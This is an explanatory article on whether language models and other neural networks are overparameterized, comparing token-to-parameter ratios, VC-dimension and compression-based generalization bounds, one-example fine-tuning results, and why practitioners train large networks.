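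The ratio of training tokens to parameters also varies within a single family of models. Alibaba trained every size of Qwen 3 on the same 36 trillion tokens. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a web page that collects developers' figures, this gives 153 tokens per parameter for the 235-billion-parameter model and 60,000 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The argument that language models are not overparameterized is therefore strongest for small models and much weaker for the largest mixtures of experts.

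Scaling experiments offer some support for the skeptics. Huang and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of transformers with 60 to 271 million parameters, and it predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. One term in the formula shrinks as the model grows, and another shrinks as the amount of text grows. For 100 million parameters and fresh text, the two terms are equal at about 17 tokens per parameter. Above that ratio, model size limits performance more than the amount of text does.

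*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) goes further and describes language modeling as still underparameterized, but it uses the word in a different sense. In that paper, a model is underparameterized if it has fewer dimensions than there are skills to learn, so that the skills interfere with each other. This compares the model with the complexity of language, not with the number of examples. A model can be too small to learn everything in human text and still have too few examples for VC theory to guarantee that it generalizes.

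### DeepSeek-V4-Pro under each definition

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good test case because its maker has published the numbers and its ratio of 21 training tokens per weight is close to the range where the definitions disagree. The calculations below use W = 1.6 trillion weights, L = 61 layers and n = 33 trillion tokens. They treat every token as an independent example, an assumption examined later. They reduce prediction to a yes-or-no question by splitting the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens into two halves and checking only which half contains the predicted token.

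**Parameter count.** There are 20.6 tokens per parameter, so by this definition the model is not overparameterized.

A model class that can fit every labeling of the corpus's n inputs must contain at least 2ⁿ functions, so its weights need at least n bits, which is 33 trillion here. At 16 bits each, the model's weights have only 25.6 trillion bits. The definition of overparameterization also requires fitting arbitrary labels on far more than n inputs, so the model falls well short of it.

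The limit on what training actually stores is even tighter. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens and measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. If that capacity also holds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is 80,000 times larger than their largest model, then DeepSeek-V4-Pro can memorize 5.8 trillion bits, or 0.17 bits per training token. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of a typical language model at around 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. This loss is the information in the text that the model fails to predict. At that rate, 5.8 trillion bits cover about 2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the corpus, even if the model uses its whole capacity for memorization.

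A large language model can't interpolate its training corpus, although it may well reproduce particular passages, especially ones that occur many times. No function can interpolate a large collection of text, because the first token of a document has no context before it. Different documents begin with different tokens, so any fixed prediction is wrong for most of them.

The formula for ReLU networks, WL·log₂(W/L) with its constant set to one, gives a VC dimension of 3.4 quadrillion. This is about 100 times n, which would make the model heavily overparameterized. But the formula is only a rough guide to a transformer with softmax attention, and the networks that reach this capacity store long strings of digits in their weights. If each weight has b bits, the VC dimension d is at most bW, so d can exceed n only if b is greater than n/W, the number of tokens per parameter, which is 20.6 here.

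DeepSeek began training the expert weights for storage at 4 bits each only after pretraining. Networks commonly train with 16-bit or 32-bit weights. The table shows what each precision implies.

| Bits per weight | Limit on d | Tokens per unit of VC dimension, at least | Loss that some distribution forces, if d is at the limit | Bound on the generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 trillion | 5.2 | 3.6% | 0.26 |
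| 16 | 25.6 trillion | 1.3 | 14% | 0.52 |
| 32 | 51.2 trillion | 0.64 | 26% | 0.73 |

At 4 or 16 bits per parameter, the number of training examples n is larger than the VC dimension d, so the model is not overparameterized by the VC comparison. At 32 bits, the upper limit on d exceeds n, so the limit no longer shows whether the model is overparameterized. However, Morris and colleagues found that training hardly uses the extra bits for storage.

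The fourth column estimates the loss that no algorithm can avoid on the least favorable distribution with reliable labels. For 4 and 16 bits, this is the distribution with one common input and many rare ones, and for 32 bits it is the uniform distribution. The true d is unknown and may be well below the limit, although a memorization capacity of 5.8 trillion bits suggests that it is at least in the trillions. With 4-bit weights, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not overparameterized for a user who accepts 25% error, because that user could have a guarantee. If d is near the limit, the model is overparameterized for a user who wants 1% error, because no guarantee is possible at that level.

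The last column comes from counting functions. There are at most 2^(bW) settings of the weights, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the generalization gap, for every function in H at once, to about

√(b·W·ln 2 / (2n)).

The confidence level adds ln(1/δ) to the numerator, which is negligible because the numerator is in the trillions. At 4 bits the bound is √(4 × 1.6 × 0.693 / 66) = 0.26. For the question about halves of the vocabulary, guessing gives an error of 50%, so a gap of 0.52 cannot guarantee better results than guessing, and a gap of 0.26 can do so only if the training error is below 24%.

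For ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the same formula at 4 bits gives a gap of 5.2. Language models are thus much closer to a classical guarantee than image classifiers are, but the guarantee is still weak and relies on treating 33 trillion tokens as independent.

### What counts as one example?

Tokens in the same document are not independent, because they share a topic, an author and a language. A 2,000-word article about a football match is closer to one draw from the distribution of articles than to thousands of draws. Whole documents can reasonably be treated as independent, at least after developers remove duplicates. Finzi and colleagues note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

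If the documents in DeepSeek's corpus average 1,000 tokens, there are 33 billion of them, and the model has 48 parameters per document, a higher ratio than those of the image classifiers. With 4-bit weights, counting documents instead of tokens as examples raises the function-counting bound on the gap from 0.26 to 8.2, which is vacuous.

Counting only documents is too pessimistic, because a long document contains more information than a short one. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household. If they interview k people per household and answers within a household have correlation ρ, then n answers are worth n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the model's errors on two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.01, and each document has 1,000 tokens, the 33 trillion tokens are worth about 3 trillion independent ones, or 1.9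 per parameter. The value 0.01 is only an illustration, but even a correlation that small reduces the ratio of examples to parameters by a factor of about 11.

Until 2024, the only non-vacuous generalization bounds for language models counted each document as one example. They applied to versions of GPT-2 compressed so severely that the models generated ungrammatical text.

### Bounds that use every token

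Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens as data points without assuming that they are independent. For each token, they compare the model's actual loss with its expected loss if that token were drawn again from the true distribution, given the same context. For a model fixed in advance, this difference is zero on average, whatever the preceding tokens are.

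The running total of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Each bet may depend on earlier results, but its expected gain is always zero. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale is likely to drift, and its bound has the same form as Hoeffding's for independent draws. To cover a model chosen after seeing the data, Lotfi and colleagues add a union bound in which a model that can be compressed to S bits has a weight of about 2^(−S). With probability at least 1 − δ, the average expected loss is then at most the training loss plus

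Δ·√((S·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

apart from a small correction, where n is the number of tokens and Δ is the range of the loss. The usual loss for language models has no upper limit, since a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which keeps the loss finite.

They applied the bound to published models after rounding the weights to a few bits each. For Llama 2, they used 2-bit weights and 1.2 trillion tokens from the Amber collection. For GPT-2, they used the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Random guessing gives a loss of about 15 bits per token and an error above 99.9%.

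| Model | Tokens per parameter | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on error of the top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 73 | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 25 | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 12 | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 171 | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 92 | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 17 | 6.39 | 58.3% |

All these bounds are non-vacuous, but within each family they get worse as the models get larger, even though the larger models predict text better. By the formula, the allowance for complexity makes up about 6 points of the 47.5% bound for the smallest Llama 2 model and about 20 points of the 58.3% bound for the largest, which leaves training errors of roughly 41% and 38%. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's top prediction is also wrong for 40% of the tokens in its corpus, the same method bounds its error at about 66% with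 4-bit weights and 92% with 16-bit weights.

The bounds reflect more than word frequencies. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of what followed the last few tokens. The best chain, which looks back one token, had a bound of 10.5 bits. The chain that looks back four tokens had a bound of 22.4 bits because its table was so large. GPT-2, with a context of 1,024 tokens, had a bound of 7.6 bits.

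The main weakness of the method is that it bounds the expected loss only for contexts in the text at hand, with the next token drawn afresh. If a model has memorized that a certain sentence about Burkina Faso ends with "Ouagadougou", it will also do well when the next token is redrawn, because there is only one sensible continuation. This shows nothing about how it does on sentences it hasn't seen. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict, particularly at the start of a sentence, so memorizing the text is not enough for a low expected loss. They also estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found correlations of 98% and 99% with the models' accuracy and perplexity on other tasks. But these models all belong to one family, in which almost any measure of quality improves with size.

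### A bound that does not worsen with scale

Finzi and colleagues bound the same quantity more tightly. Their complexity term is, up to a negligible addition,

C = (W/n)·b·ln 2,

or the number of parameters per token times the information in each parameter. If V is the size of the vocabulary, the gap between the expected loss of a rounded and smoothed model and the training loss of the original model is at most

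C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss from rounding the weights).

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and √(2C) accounts for the effect of smoothing the predictions. The bound of Lotfi and colleagues multiplies the range of the loss by √(C/2), whereas the largest term here multiplies it by C. This is the same kind of improvement as going from d/ε² to d/ε in the realizable case. When the loss varies little, large deviations from its average are rarer than Hoeffding's or Azuma's inequality allows.

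Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, so C is about 1/9 and ln V about 11. The bound on the gap is then about 1.8 nats per token, made up of 1.2 for complexity, 0.03 for variation, 0.5 for smoothing and 0.1 for rounding. Since the training loss is about 2 nats, the expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. This is far from vacuous, but the allowance for the gap is almost as large as the training loss, and the gaps measured in pretraining are far smaller.

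For DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 4-bit weights, C is 0.13. The complexity term is 1.6 nats and the smoothing term is 0.5 nats, while guessing gives a loss of 11.8 nats.

Finzi and colleagues tested the formula on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training text and checkpoints from throughout training, so Finzi and colleagues could use the checkpoint at which each model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and computed the bound at 99% confidence. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it lost too much quality in rounding. The bound fell as the models grew. Loss variation and rounding error shrank with size, while the complexity and smoothing terms, which make up most of the bound, stayed the same because W/n was constant.

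Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model takes from its training text without counting its weights. Their estimate treats training as a way to send the text to a receiver who starts with an identical untrained model. The sender encodes each piece of text using the current model, and both then train on that piece, so their models stay identical. The total length of the message in bits is the sum of the losses during training. If the receiver had the final model from the start, the length would be the final loss times the number of tokens. The difference between the two lengths is roughly the information in the final model.

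For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. It is larger than the 4-bit count for all the Pythia models, but the two curves would cross at 20 to 30 billion parameters. If the trend continues, the information per token falls as models grow, even if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights would then be irrelevant to the bound. But the trend comes from models with at most a few billion parameters, and as Finzi and colleagues point out, the calculation does not explain the shape of the loss curve.

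Another approach counts the features a model uses, not its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds that are only just non-vacuous: 14.8 bits per token for the smallest GPT-2 model, where guessing gives 15.6, and 13.6 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 18.0.

### Training in a single pass

VC theory assumes a learner that can reuse its training set without limit and may fit accidental features of it. In much of pretraining, developers instead shuffle the text, divide it into batches, and use each batch about once. When the model first processes a batch, its weights depend only on earlier batches, so its loss on the new batch is an unbiased estimate of its population loss at that point in training.

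We can make this precise with another martingale. Suppose the documents are independent, and record the model's error rate on each document before it trains on that document. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average population loss of the successive models exceeds the average recorded loss by at most

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is now the number of documents. For 33 billion documents and δ = 0.01, this is 0.000008. The formula has no term for the size of the hypothesis class, because no model is ever tested on data that influenced it. A network with a thousand times as many parameters would have the same bound.

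A small generalization gap is expected for a model trained this way, and it is not evidence against overparameterization. However, the bound does not guarantee a low loss or compare the model with the best function in H. The lower bounds based on shattered sets apply to every algorithm, including one that sees each example once, so some distributions would keep the loss high. These bounds leave unexplained why the loss falls so far with so few examples per parameter.

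*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the first 210 billion tokens of the OLMo 2 training data, a published, randomly shuffled collection of 3.9 trillion tokens. The remaining 3.6 trillion tokens come from the same distribution and were not used in training, so any sample of them is an unusually clean test of the model. The researchers set aside 200 million tokens for validation.

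DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about one pass through its data, training on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of "more than 32T", but the tracker lists OLMo 2 32B at 1.5 passes. Web text also contains many near-copies, so the same passage may appear several times in one pass. Huang and colleagues say developers commonly repeat the best sources for several epochs, since good text is running short. Repetition did not cause overfitting in their experiments, which ran for up to four epochs. For a model with 134 million parameters, four epochs were as useful as 3.0 to 3.9 epochs of fresh text. Even if developers spread the median of 1,040 tokens per parameter over four epochs, there would be 260 unique tokens per parameter.

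Language models do overfit when training text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with hundreds of millions of parameters overfit when trained repeatedly on a small fixed corpus.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples, or one

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by continuing to train it on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. LIMA, a 2023 model with 65 billion parameters, learned to follow instructions from 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. That is 65 million parameters per example, or 65,000 per token even if every answer had 1,000 tokens. By parameter count and by the VC comparison, this is a far more extreme case than any image classifier discussed above.

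Counting the pretraining text as well does not change this. Pretraining supplies examples of how documents continue, while fine-tuning concerns how an assistant should answer requests. These are different distributions, so a guarantee for pretraining does not cover fine-tuning.

Engineers often fine-tune only some of a model's parameters, but they rarely train fewer parameters than they have examples. In low-rank adaptation, they freeze a weight matrix and learn a correction to it, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a width of 7,168, so a rank-16 correction to a 7,168 by 7,168 matrix has about 229,000 parameters instead of 51 million. With 1,000 training examples, that is still about 229 parameters per example, and a full network needs many such corrections.

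The most extreme case so far is training on a single example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts with correct final answers more likely. Here the model made 1,024 attempts at the same problem at each step. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with many different problems. The one-problem scores in the table come from one of these, and the two-problem scores come from training on that problem together with another, which asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail.

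| Training set | Score on MATH500 | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 problems | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

When trained on either problem alone, the model was solving it almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps after that. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1,800 on the other, its reasoning on the training problem had degenerated into a mixture of languages that still contained the correct calculation. Its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate, so in the terms used here, it overfitted its one example but still generalized.

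One example can't contain enough information to teach mathematics, and the details of the experiment suggest that it didn't. Before training, the model could already do every step of the sail problem except the last, a cube root. The answer in the data set was also slightly wrong, 12.8 instead of 12.7. Training with no reward for correct answers, only a term that encourages varied output, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, most of the total gain. For some problems, much of the gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, as it did when trained on the full set.

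"One example" also understates the data involved, because Wang and colleagues chose the problems by first training the model on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much its success on each varied. The choice was not critical, since nearly every problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more, except those the model could hardly ever solve. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can also improve a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects works better than naturally occurring ones.

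These results fit the idea that fine-tuning mostly selects among abilities that pretraining has already produced. If so, the number of examples needed depends on the number of candidates rather than the number of weights. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 1,000 examples are enough to estimate the error rates of 2.4 million candidate functions to within 10 percentage points, all at once and with 99% confidence, provided the candidates are fixed beforehand. The weights can still represent vastly more functions than that, so the restriction has to come from the pretrained weights and the training procedure, not from the hypothesis class.

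More pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that, beyond some point, additional pretraining improved a model's performance before fine-tuning but worsened it afterward. Models that had trained longer also forgot more when their weights changed by a given amount. The classical guarantees improve with a higher ratio of tokens to parameters, but a high ratio can therefore be a disadvantage in fine-tuning, where those guarantees fail.

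## Why do practitioners train networks this large?

Engineers mostly train large networks, even though smaller ones would come closer to a VC guarantee, because large networks are easier to train, often predict better on new data, and can be adapted by others to new tasks. A large network can also fit its training set more smoothly than a small one. Some of these benefits seem to depend on the network being large during training rather than afterward.

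### Small networks are hard to train

A small network may be able to represent a good rule that no fast algorithm can find. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a tiny network can fit a given training set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) points out that minimizing the training error is NP-hard even for a network with three hidden units.

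Yet large networks routinely reach zero training loss, even on random labels. Having more parameters than examples explains why suitable weights exist, but not why gradient descent finds them. (Gradient descent is SGD using the whole training set at every step.) The loss is not a convex, bowl-shaped function of the weights, so the search could get stuck. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that it does not get stuck if a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough. Their network has m hidden units and computes

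f(x) = (1/√m)·(a₁·max(w₁·x, 0) + … + aₘ·max(wₘ·x, 0)).

The input weights w start at random values. The output weights a are set randomly to +1 or −1 and stay fixed. All inputs have length 1, and the loss is the squared error.

The proof follows the predictions instead of the weights. Let rⱼ be the residual on example j, meaning the target output minus the current prediction. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the prediction for example i at the rate

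Hᵢ₁·r₁ + … + Hᵢₙ·rₙ,

where Hᵢⱼ is the product xᵢ·xⱼ multiplied by the share of hidden units that are on for both inputs. The number Hᵢⱼ measures how far correcting the prediction for example j also moves the prediction for example i. The n × n table of these numbers is called the kernel matrix.

If the kernel matrix H never changed, the residuals would shrink exponentially, at a rate of at least its smallest eigenvalue, λ₀. Suppose two unit-length inputs are at an angle of 60 degrees. A random unit is active for each input half the time and for both a third of the time. H therefore has 1/2 on the diagonal, and its other entries are the cosine of the angle times the chance that the unit is active for both, or 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The error that the two examples have in common then shrinks at a rate of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and the difference between their errors at a rate of 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. If the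 angle is 1 degree, the difference shrinks about 117 times more slowly, because almost any change to the weights that raises one prediction also raises the other. Du and colleagues showed that λ₀ is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel.

The kernel matrix does change during training, but only when units switch on or off for some input. A unit can switch for an input only if its weights started close to the switching point, or if they move a long way. In a wide network they don't need to move far, because many units share the work. While H stays near its starting value, the residuals shrink exponentially, and no unit's weights travel further than the order of n/(λ₀√m) in total. The proof needs this distance to be below the order of λ₀/n², which is short enough that few units switch and H does stay near its starting value. Both conditions hold if m is at least of order

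n⁶ / λ₀⁴.

For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ hidden units, and dividing by λ₀⁴ increases this at least 16-fold because λ₀ is at most 1/2. The one-hidden-layer network in the random-label experiments had about 500 units and fitted 99% of the labels, so the width in the theorem is sufficient but far larger than necessary. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities and expected that better ones would reduce this width.

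Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep networks, including convolutional ones, and to SGD. They showed that the loss is almost convex in a region around the random starting weights. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They acknowledge that their polynomials are "quite large", mostly because of the kink in the ReLU. Earlier proofs needed a width that was infinite or grew exponentially with depth.

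In both proofs the network behaves like a kernel machine whose kernel, its measure of similarity between inputs, is fixed at the start of training. Practical networks are much narrower, and their weights may move enough to change the kernel, so their training may succeed for another reason. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite follow-up work on three-layer networks that learn functions no kernel method can learn as efficiently.

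An older result applies to networks of realistic width. According to Du and colleagues, Daniel Soudry and Yair Carmon showed in 2016 that if the number of hidden units times the input dimension is at least n, the number of training examples, every local minimum where the loss is differentiable has zero training error. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, 17 hidden units meet this condition. But the loss also has kinks, where it is not differentiable, and the result does not show that gradient descent avoids ending at one.

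A network can also fit its training set without learning to predict new examples. Neyshabur and colleagues describe a hardness result for targets that a small network with one hidden layer can represent exactly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error better than 1/2, the error of random guessing, on all such targets, even if it trains a much larger network. Width removes an obstacle to fitting the examples, but success on new data still depends on the kind of problem.

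### Test error keeps falling as networks grow

Practitioners also choose large networks because they often have lower test error. The classical view was that test error would fall as a network grew large enough to represent the target, then rise as it began to overfit. In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this by training ReLU networks with one hidden layer, without weight decay or early stopping, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 100 pixels.

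On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Each unit has 110 weights (100 for the pixels and 10 for the categories), so this network fitted 50,000 images with 3,520 weights. Larger networks could not fit the training set any better, but their test error kept falling. It did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the images, at about 455 units.

Larger networks might have lower test error simply because they can represent the true rule better. Neyshabur, Tomioka, and Srebro tested this in "In Search of the Real Inductive Bias" by training a network with 4 hidden units on all of MNIST, including the test images, and changing every label to match that network's answer. They did the same for CIFAR-10 with 16 units. A network of that size could then represent the target exactly, so larger networks could not represent it any better. When they trained networks of many sizes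 on 2,000 of the relabeled images, test error again kept falling as networks grew past the size needed for zero training error. Replacing 5% of the labels with random ones caused no significant overfitting.

A method that uses the whole training set at every step gave almost identical results, so the randomness of SGD was not the cause either. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that something other than network size was limiting the complexity of the learned functions, and suggested that training favors solutions with small weights. The experiments used small networks and tiny images, but the conclusion that size alone does not cause overfitting shaped much of the later research.

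### Language models on a fixed amount of text

Language models have to be tested separately because they can overfit when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto fixed the training set at 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. They expect this to become a practical question because the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

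By DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on this much text should have 10 million parameters. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest was 140 times the recommended size and had seven parameters per token. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, repeating the text lowered the loss on held-out text at first, but with more epochs that loss rose while training loss kept falling, which is ordinary overfitting. Even after they tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was worse than the 600-million one.

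The result changed when they also tuned weight decay. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. Loss then fell steadily with size, following the formula

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions and loss is in nats per token. Doubling the size thus roughly halves the distance to a floor of 3.43. They later trained models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, and the formula predicted their losses to within 0.01. The 3.2-billion model has 16 parameters per token. The steady decline agrees with theory for regression, in which well-tuned regularization removes double descent.

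Tuning had to be done jointly for each size, which may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Loss no longer fell steadily with size when every model used the weight decay that was best for the smallest one. In an earlier scaling law, described in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), repeated text and surplus parameters have less and less value, but repetition is never harmful. That law was based on data that excluded most of the runs that overfitted.

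Averaging the predictions of several models worked better than using one big model. The models in such an ensemble are trained independently, from different starting weights and with the text in a different order. Three 300-million-parameter models together had a lower loss than the formula predicts for a single model of unlimited size. The best models for a large ensemble were slightly overfitted, trained with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that were best for a model used alone.

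| Recipe, trained on 200 million tokens | Loss | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best size | 3.75 | measured |
| Tuned weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | measured |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| Eight models of 300 million parameters each | 3.32 | measured |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | extrapolated |

A drop in loss from 3.75 to 3.43 means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, a probability about 38% higher. Kim and colleagues also expressed the gains as data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. By extrapolation, it is 2.29 for a single model of unlimited size and 5.17 for both limits combined. Without extrapolation, it is 2.09 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3.75 for five such models. Average accuracy on three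 question-answering benchmarks also rose, from 55% for the best model with standard weight decay to 64% for the best ensemble.

The limits are less certain than the measured losses. The formula has three constants fitted to four models, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* recommends treating the limits as rough estimates. The experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a 20,000th of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus. Larger models also took more compute to train, because compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. Eight epochs of the 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 1,100 times as much compute as one epoch of the recommended 10-million-parameter model.

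When computing power is scarce, it is better used to train a smaller network on more text, and smaller networks also cost less to run. Large networks therefore have the clearest advantage when data are limited and computing power is cheap, which is where VC theory gives the strongest reason to avoid them.

### Nobody knows the right size in advance

A network too small to represent the target will have some error no matter how many examples it is trained on. The main drawback of a network larger than necessary may be the extra time and money it takes, provided that training favors simple functions. An engineer who doesn't know how complicated the target is therefore has reason to risk choosing a network that is too large.

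For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output, Neyshabur and colleagues proved that weight decay makes extra units harmless in this sense. Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to half the sum of the squared weights. Doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged, so the best solution scales each unit's weights to minimize the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the length of the unit's input weight vector equals the absolute value of its output weight. If u is that length and v is the output weight before rescaling, the smallest penalty for the unit is proportional to u·|v|.

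The penalty therefore limits the combined strength of all the units, not how many there are. A hundred identical units, each with a hundredth of the strength, incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Even with infinitely many units available, some best solution needs only n + 1 of them, so adding units beyond that does not change the lowest penalized loss. Past that point, the strength of the penalty, rather than the number of units, limits the network's complexity.

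According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), if some narrow network can express the target, a typical larger network trained without any penalty will generalize well.

Engineers still have to choose how strongly to regularize. In the language-model experiments, the best weight decay was four times higher for the largest models than for the smallest, and the largest models overfitted at the default value. An oversized network does little harm only if engineers can tune the regularization, which requires held-out data and many training runs. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest penalized loss.

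### Adapting a large pretrained model

Many users adapt a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch, so a laboratory pays to train the large model once and many people benefit.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* tests this with Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained Meta model with about 3 billion parameters. It compares training on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text, little more than one token per parameter, with training on all 73 billion. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

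| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, standard settings, one epoch | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, four epochs | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, standard settings | 39.2% |

With careful training, 4 billion tokens thus worked as well as 73 billion. The heavy weight decay that had been essential for training from scratch did not help when training started from a pretrained model. Averaging the weights of the eight models into one model of the original size worked slightly better than the ensemble, at 41.3%. Averaging the weights of models trained from scratch gave scores close to random guessing. The usual explanation is that models that start from the same pretrained weights end up in the same region of the loss surface, where an average of good weights is also good.

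This experiment used only one model size, so it shows the value of pretraining more than that of size. Size matters indirectly, because a larger model can learn more from a very large corpus, and its users can draw on what it has learned.

### Smooth interpolation needs room

A function that fits its training set may still be useless if it changes abruptly between the examples. For example, an imperceptible change to a few pixels might switch an image classifier's label from cat to airplane. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly, and proposed this as a partial explanation for the size of deep networks.

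They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, s, which is the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Let k be the input dimension and W the number of parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, any function that fits the training set better than the noise level has

s ≥ √(nk/W).

About n parameters are enough to fit n examples. By this formula, a network with n parameters has an s of at least √k, or 28 for images of 784 pixels. The formula requires nk parameters, k times as many, to bring s down to about 1 and interpolate smoothly.

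The proof uses the union bound, as in the first sample-size calculation for finite classes. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant, because its value on almost every input is close to its average. It can't be close to both +1 and −1, so it reaches at least one of the two labels with a probability of only about e^(−k/s²). Roughly half of the n examples have that label, so the function fits all of them with a probability of order e^(−nk/s²), with constants in the exponent left out. In a class of N functions, the chance that any one of them succeeds is at most

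N·e^(−nk/s²).

Networks with W parameters, each bounded in size, can represent about e^W different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If W is much smaller than nk/s², the chance is negligible, and rearranging this condition gives the law.

The theorem needs three assumptions. First, the inputs must come from a distribution with a concentration property called isoperimetry, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a sphere, or from a mixture of such distributions. Second, the labels must be noisy, since otherwise the class might contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly. Third, small changes in the parameters must produce small changes in the function, and no parameter can be extremely large. Without a limit on parameter size, the law fails for three-layer networks.

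The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so a function can fit all n examples with a smooth bump of the right height around each one. Storing the examples takes n(k + 1) numbers.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law of robustness with experiments that trained networks to resist small changes to MNIST images. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images and an effective dimension well below its 784 pixels, because handwritten digits vary in only a few ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, while the classical rule of one parameter per example gives tens of thousands. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative".

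"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that robust classification on ImageNet needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with the 100 million to 1 billion in networks trained for it at the time. The estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but the paper also cites research that puts it at about 40. Multiplying 40 by the 14 million images in the full collection would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, which the largest networks of 2021 already exceeded.

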